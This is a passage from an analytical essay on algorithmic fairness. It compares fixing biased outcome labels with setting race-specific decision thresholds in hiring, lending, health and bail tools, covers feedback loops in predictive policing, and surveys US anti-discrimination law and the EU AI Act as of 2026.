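Equal rates may also discourage anyone from looking further. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. He calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself already distracts from a broken hiring process. He thinks fairness measures should be warnings that something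 may be wrong, never constraints to satisfy.

Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reforms. With the health algorithm, at least, measuring a disparity led to a deeper repair, since the manufacturer began work on a new label after the researchers contacted it about their results. But the researchers had measured the disparity in illness, and an audit of costs would have given the company no reason to change anything.

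The case for fixing the labels first is stronger when they record the wrong outcome or when it is unclear which group has the higher true false positive rate, because nobody can then say that adjusting the thresholds would help. Waiting is harder to defend when the direction of the gap is clear and better labels are years away. A court that adjusts thresholds in the meantime should publish the range of possible true false positive rates and set a date for reviewing the labels, so that people don't stop investigating once the measured rates match.

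### Correct labels can still give unequal error rates

Fixing the labels usually leaves the false positive rates unequal. In the invented court example, even with correct labels and a calibrated score, a single cut-off gave rates of 36% and 16% because the groups had different distributions of risk.

In the diabetes study, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used the better label and a model that included race and ethnicity, and recommended screening anyone with a risk above 1.5%. This would miss 1.7% of white people with diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. The false positive rates would differ too, because the rule screens 93% of Asian people and 76% of white people, and most of those screened don't have diabetes.

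With separate risk cut-offs of 0.9% for white people and 2.5% for Asian people, the rule would miss 0.7% of cases in each group. The hospital would then screen some white people for whom the test isn't worthwhile, and fail to screen some Asian people who would benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think this is hard to justify by its consequences, since a test is worth having at the same level of risk whatever a person's race.

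Someone who wants equal error rates for their own sake, or because wrongful detention harms one community more, may still need to both fix the labels and adjust the thresholds. The labels should be fixed first if possible, because new labels change who counts as a negative, and retraining on them changes the scores. Anyone who set thresholds using the old labels would have to set them again.

### New cut-offs change the next set of labels

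Even good cut-offs can become wrong later, because they affect whose outcomes the court will observe. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this problem in software that decides where to send police. Their model is an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the police draw a ball, visit the area it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

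In a model where police visit areas in proportion to their recorded crimes, an area with more records gets more visits, so the police discover and record still more crimes there. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the police eventually spend all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on the initial records. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

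The repair is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area, so that the remaining crimes reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues say this is closely related to weighting each crime by one divided by the chance that police visit its area, much like the reweighting used for released defendants. The researchers assume that officers discover crimes in proportion to how common they are, and warn that the repair may fail otherwise.

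They suspect that tools for predicting reoffending have similar problems, because a court learns the outcomes only of people it releases. Suppose the actual false positive rate is 16% in both group A and group B. Judges release everyone who isn't flagged, a quarter of the flagged defendants in A, and a tenth of those in B. Among released defendants, the measured false positive rates are 4.5% for A and 1.9% for B.

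An analyst who trusts these figures will lower B's cut-off until the measured rates match, which raises B's true false positive rate to 18%. Judges then detain most of the newly flagged people, so their outcomes are missing from the next year's data. B's measured rate falls below A's again, and the analyst lowers the cut-off further. After five rounds, B's true rate is about 25% and is heading for 32%, twice A's. Weighting each flagged defendant who was released by 4 in A and 10 in B would have shown at the start that the true rates were equal, provided that judges chose at random which flagged defendants to release.

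A decision can also change the outcome itself. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. A hospital that retrains its model on the next year's costs may then conclude that these patients need even more help, while one that retrains on health may conclude that they never needed it.

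A court therefore has to estimate the error rates again after each change, so it needs to keep every defendant's score, flag and release decision. The new data can also help test the score's predictions. When the invented court raised A's cut-off from 50% to 70%, it removed flags from 200 people with a predicted risk of 50%. If judges release them, the court can see whether about half are rearrested.

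## What does the law say about group thresholds and about labels?

Group-specific cut-offs can be illegal even when every error rate is estimated correctly. In the United States, race-specific cut-offs are illegal for job tests and hard to defend legally for almost any other purpose. Using better labels carries less legal risk, but since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules that gave institutions a reason to look for them.

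### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes more of one group, without a good enough reason for the rule. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, and neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the job. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

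A court that sets a different cut-off for each race to avoid disparate impact risks a claim of disparate treatment. In the invented court example, the court uses the adjusted cut-offs to detain people in B who score 50% and release people in A with the same score. Someone detained in B with that score can object that the court would have released them if they were in A.

Fear of a disparate impact claim does not by itself justify a race-based decision. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

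### Jobs, loans and bail

The ban on group-specific thresholds is clearest in employment. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main statute, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, forbids employers to change people's results on a job test, or hold them to different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule in 1991 to end "race norming", which meant converting applicants' scores on a government aptitude test into rankings within their own racial group.

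The ban has no exception for employers who want equal error rates. It is less clear whether software that scores CVs counts as an "employment related test". An employer would gain little by showing that it doesn't, because Title VII also forbids employers from making race even one motivating factor in an employment decision.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and certain other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. Most lenders therefore lack the data to apply a race-specific cut-off. Special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups, were one exception to these restrictions. A 2026 rule prohibits or restricts programmes that choose customers by race, sex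 or religion, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

Criminal courts have no equivalent of Title VII, so the main constraint is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate this guarantee simply because it affects more people of one race. A Black defendant in Broward County therefore could not win on the gap in false positive rates alone. But if the county gave each race its own cut-off, judges would apply strict scrutiny, and the county would have to show that it had a compelling reason and could not achieve its aim without race-specific cut-offs. Remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination can be a compelling reason, but a general wish to equalise error rates probably is not.

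In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known case about COMPAS, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted that the tool could take account of sex because doing so made it more accurate. The ruling doesn't settle whether group-specific thresholds are lawful, because the defendant argued that the use of sex denied him due process, not equal protection, and courts apply a less demanding test for sex than for race.

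### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which can include police forces and courts.

From 1977, Regulation B noted that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that language and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Disparate impact still applies to most home loans through the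 Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also recognise it (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

For employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department published in June. The Office argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It views disparate impact as only a tool for uncovering intentional discrimination. It argues that an employer should win if its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume aptitude tests and background checks meet this standard.

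The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies. It doesn't amend Title VII or stop workers from suing (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An employer who relies on it could still lose in court.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on hiring people with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance had warned employers that an arrest does not establish that someone committed a crime, which is also why arrests make poor labels.

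### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact (a "less discriminatory alternative") that the employer refuses to adopt.

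For a job test, the alternative could be a different label, a smaller set of predictors or a retrained model, but not a race-specific cut-off, which the 1991 ban rules out. The searches described earlier, which look for the fairest model at a given level of accuracy, are therefore useful as legal evidence as well as for design.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an alternative employment practice must be equally effective, including in cost, and that the worker should lose if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The statute leaves some room for a looser test, because Congress tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989. At that point, only a plurality of Supreme Court justices had used the phrase "equally effective". A majority endorsed it the next day, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*.

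Both tests require a measure of effectiveness, and the result depends on the label. Employment law didn't govern the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but their figures show how much the result can change. The model trained on illness is about a quarter less effective than the one trained on cost when effectiveness is measured by the share of total cost its chosen patients account for, so it would fail as an alternative. But it is about 40% more effective when the measure is the share of chronic conditions those patients have.

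The same problem arises when the label measures the right outcome but the records are biased. Suppose supervisors rate 30 of 100 good workers in one group as poor. A hiring model that correctly picks all 100 will appear to have made 30 mistakes, and a model that has learned the supervisors' bias will look better. Outcomes can also be missing, since an employer sees the performance only of people it hired. Liu and colleagues warn that findings about whether an alternative exists may be wrong for this reason.

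The worker therefore has to challenge the label before comparing the models. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, provides the basis for this challenge in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel would give employers wide latitude to define their own goals. An employer could then say that its goal was to hire people whom supervisors rate highly, and the biased ratings would become the correct label by definition.

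The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, are the nearest American rule to a duty to check labels. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the employer has to validate it, often by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance. The performance measure, or "criterion", is a label, and employers have to document how they observed and recorded it and examine it for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. They also have to report any statistical adjustment for imperfect reliability, which is a form of label noise, or for a restricted range of scores, which arises when only people who did well on the test are hired and rated.

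These rules do not require an audit against true outcomes, and they may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the validation requirements unlawful, partly because one kind of study involves 34 "essential" items of documentation. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

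### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data directly. It imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, and those law enforcement uses to assess whether someone will reoffend.

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. The provider, the organisation that develops the system, must have suitable practices for collecting and labelling data and must state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them.

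Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, as in the predictive policing example.

Neither article explicitly requires anyone to compare labels with true outcomes. A regulator could argue that a provider can't know whether its data are free of errors without auditing a sample. The provider could reply that an audit was too expensive to be possible. Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules don't define how providers should show that they have made enough effort to detect and reduce bias. A provider might also report accuracy only for people with recorded outcomes, and Liu and colleagues warn that the required documentation could then systematically omit the outcomes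 that matter most.

The duty to state assumptions may be more useful. A company that predicts rearrest would presumably have to write down that it is using arrests as a proxy for offences, and a regulator could then question that specific assumption.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

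Comparing error rates by race requires data on race, which EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 makes an exception when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, share the data with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. (The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus extended the exception beyond high-risk systems, so providers need to check the amended wording.)

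This exception suits an audit of labels better than it suits group cut-offs. An audit needs each person's race only until it ends, but for as long as a system with group cut-offs runs, the bank or employer using it would have to hold the race of every new applicant.

### How EU equality law treats group cut-offs

A law that allows an organisation to process data on race does not necessarily allow it to base decisions on race. The EU's equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly match disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer or lender can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it has almost no such defence for direct discrimination by race.

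In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when accurate statistics showed that their risks differed. A lender with a separate cut-off for each sex would probably face the same objection.

The directives allow "positive action", meaning measures by member states to prevent or compensate for disadvantage. The Court has read this narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave professorships to sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men unless the gap in qualifications was too great. An automatic change in one group's cut-off looks similar. The directive on race covers areas such as work, education and services but not criminal justice, so a defendant challenging a bail decision would have to rely on human rights law instead.

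### Which repair carries more legal risk?

Correcting labels lowers the legal risk only if everyone then faces the same rule, and many of the corrections described earlier don't lead to one. An analyst who estimates the number of hidden positives, or reweights released defendants, to set a better cut-off for each race still applies a different rule to each race. So do the New York bail algorithms that subtract an amount from every Black defendant's score or characteristics.

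| Repair | Does race change the decision for two otherwise identical people? | Legal risk in the United States | Legal risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-off for each race | Yes | High; illegal for job tests | High; probably direct discrimination |
| Correct training labels by race, then use one model and one cut-off | No, if the model does not use race | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Choose a better label for everyone | No | Low, unless the aim is to change the racial balance | Low |
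| Audit the labels by race | No | Low | Low, if the conditions for sensitive data are met |

The company behind the health algorithm chose a better label for all patients, and its model did not use race. A white patient who lost a place in the programme to a sicker Black patient would struggle to claim disparate treatment, because the programme exists to help sick people.

The motive for changing a label could still create legal problems. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company may replace cost with illness as the label because cost is a poor measure of need, but not because cost selects too few Black patients. These reasons are hard to separate when the racial gap revealed that the label was bad.

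The Supreme Court may soon clarify this. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Pupils qualify for a lottery through a standardised test, and those at more affluent schools need higher scores. The cut-offs don't depend on race, but a group of parents claims that the county designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were still doing better than their share of applicants would suggest. The justices will consider whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. If the parents don't have to show it, people who lose out from a new label may find it easier to sue over the motive behind it.

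Timing also affects the legal risk. In *Ricci*, the Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam, but it accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone. An institution that checks its labels before it scores anyone is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that changes them after seeing who was selected.

Legal scholars disagree about whether designers should use race to correct the data. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue for letting some algorithms see race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils, only an algorithm that knows the pupils' race can learn that those pupils get better college grades than their letters suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the legal position is not entirely clear. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*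 (2022), Pauline Kim objects to scholars who treat every such correction as affirmative action in need of special justification. She thinks that some uses of race do not discriminate against anyone, and that courts should first ask whether a particular use does. The Office of Legal Counsel's position leaves much less room for that question.

I find Kim's approach more sensible, because removing an error that counts against one group is different from giving that group an advantage. But it works only if the designer can show there was an error. Kleinberg and colleagues' example has the same limit, because it assumes the college grades are accurate. If professors also mark Black students down, an algorithm that sees race will learn the professors' bias. A designer who wants to defend a race-aware correction in court therefore needs evidence of the true outcomes, and the most direct way to get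 it is to audit the labels.
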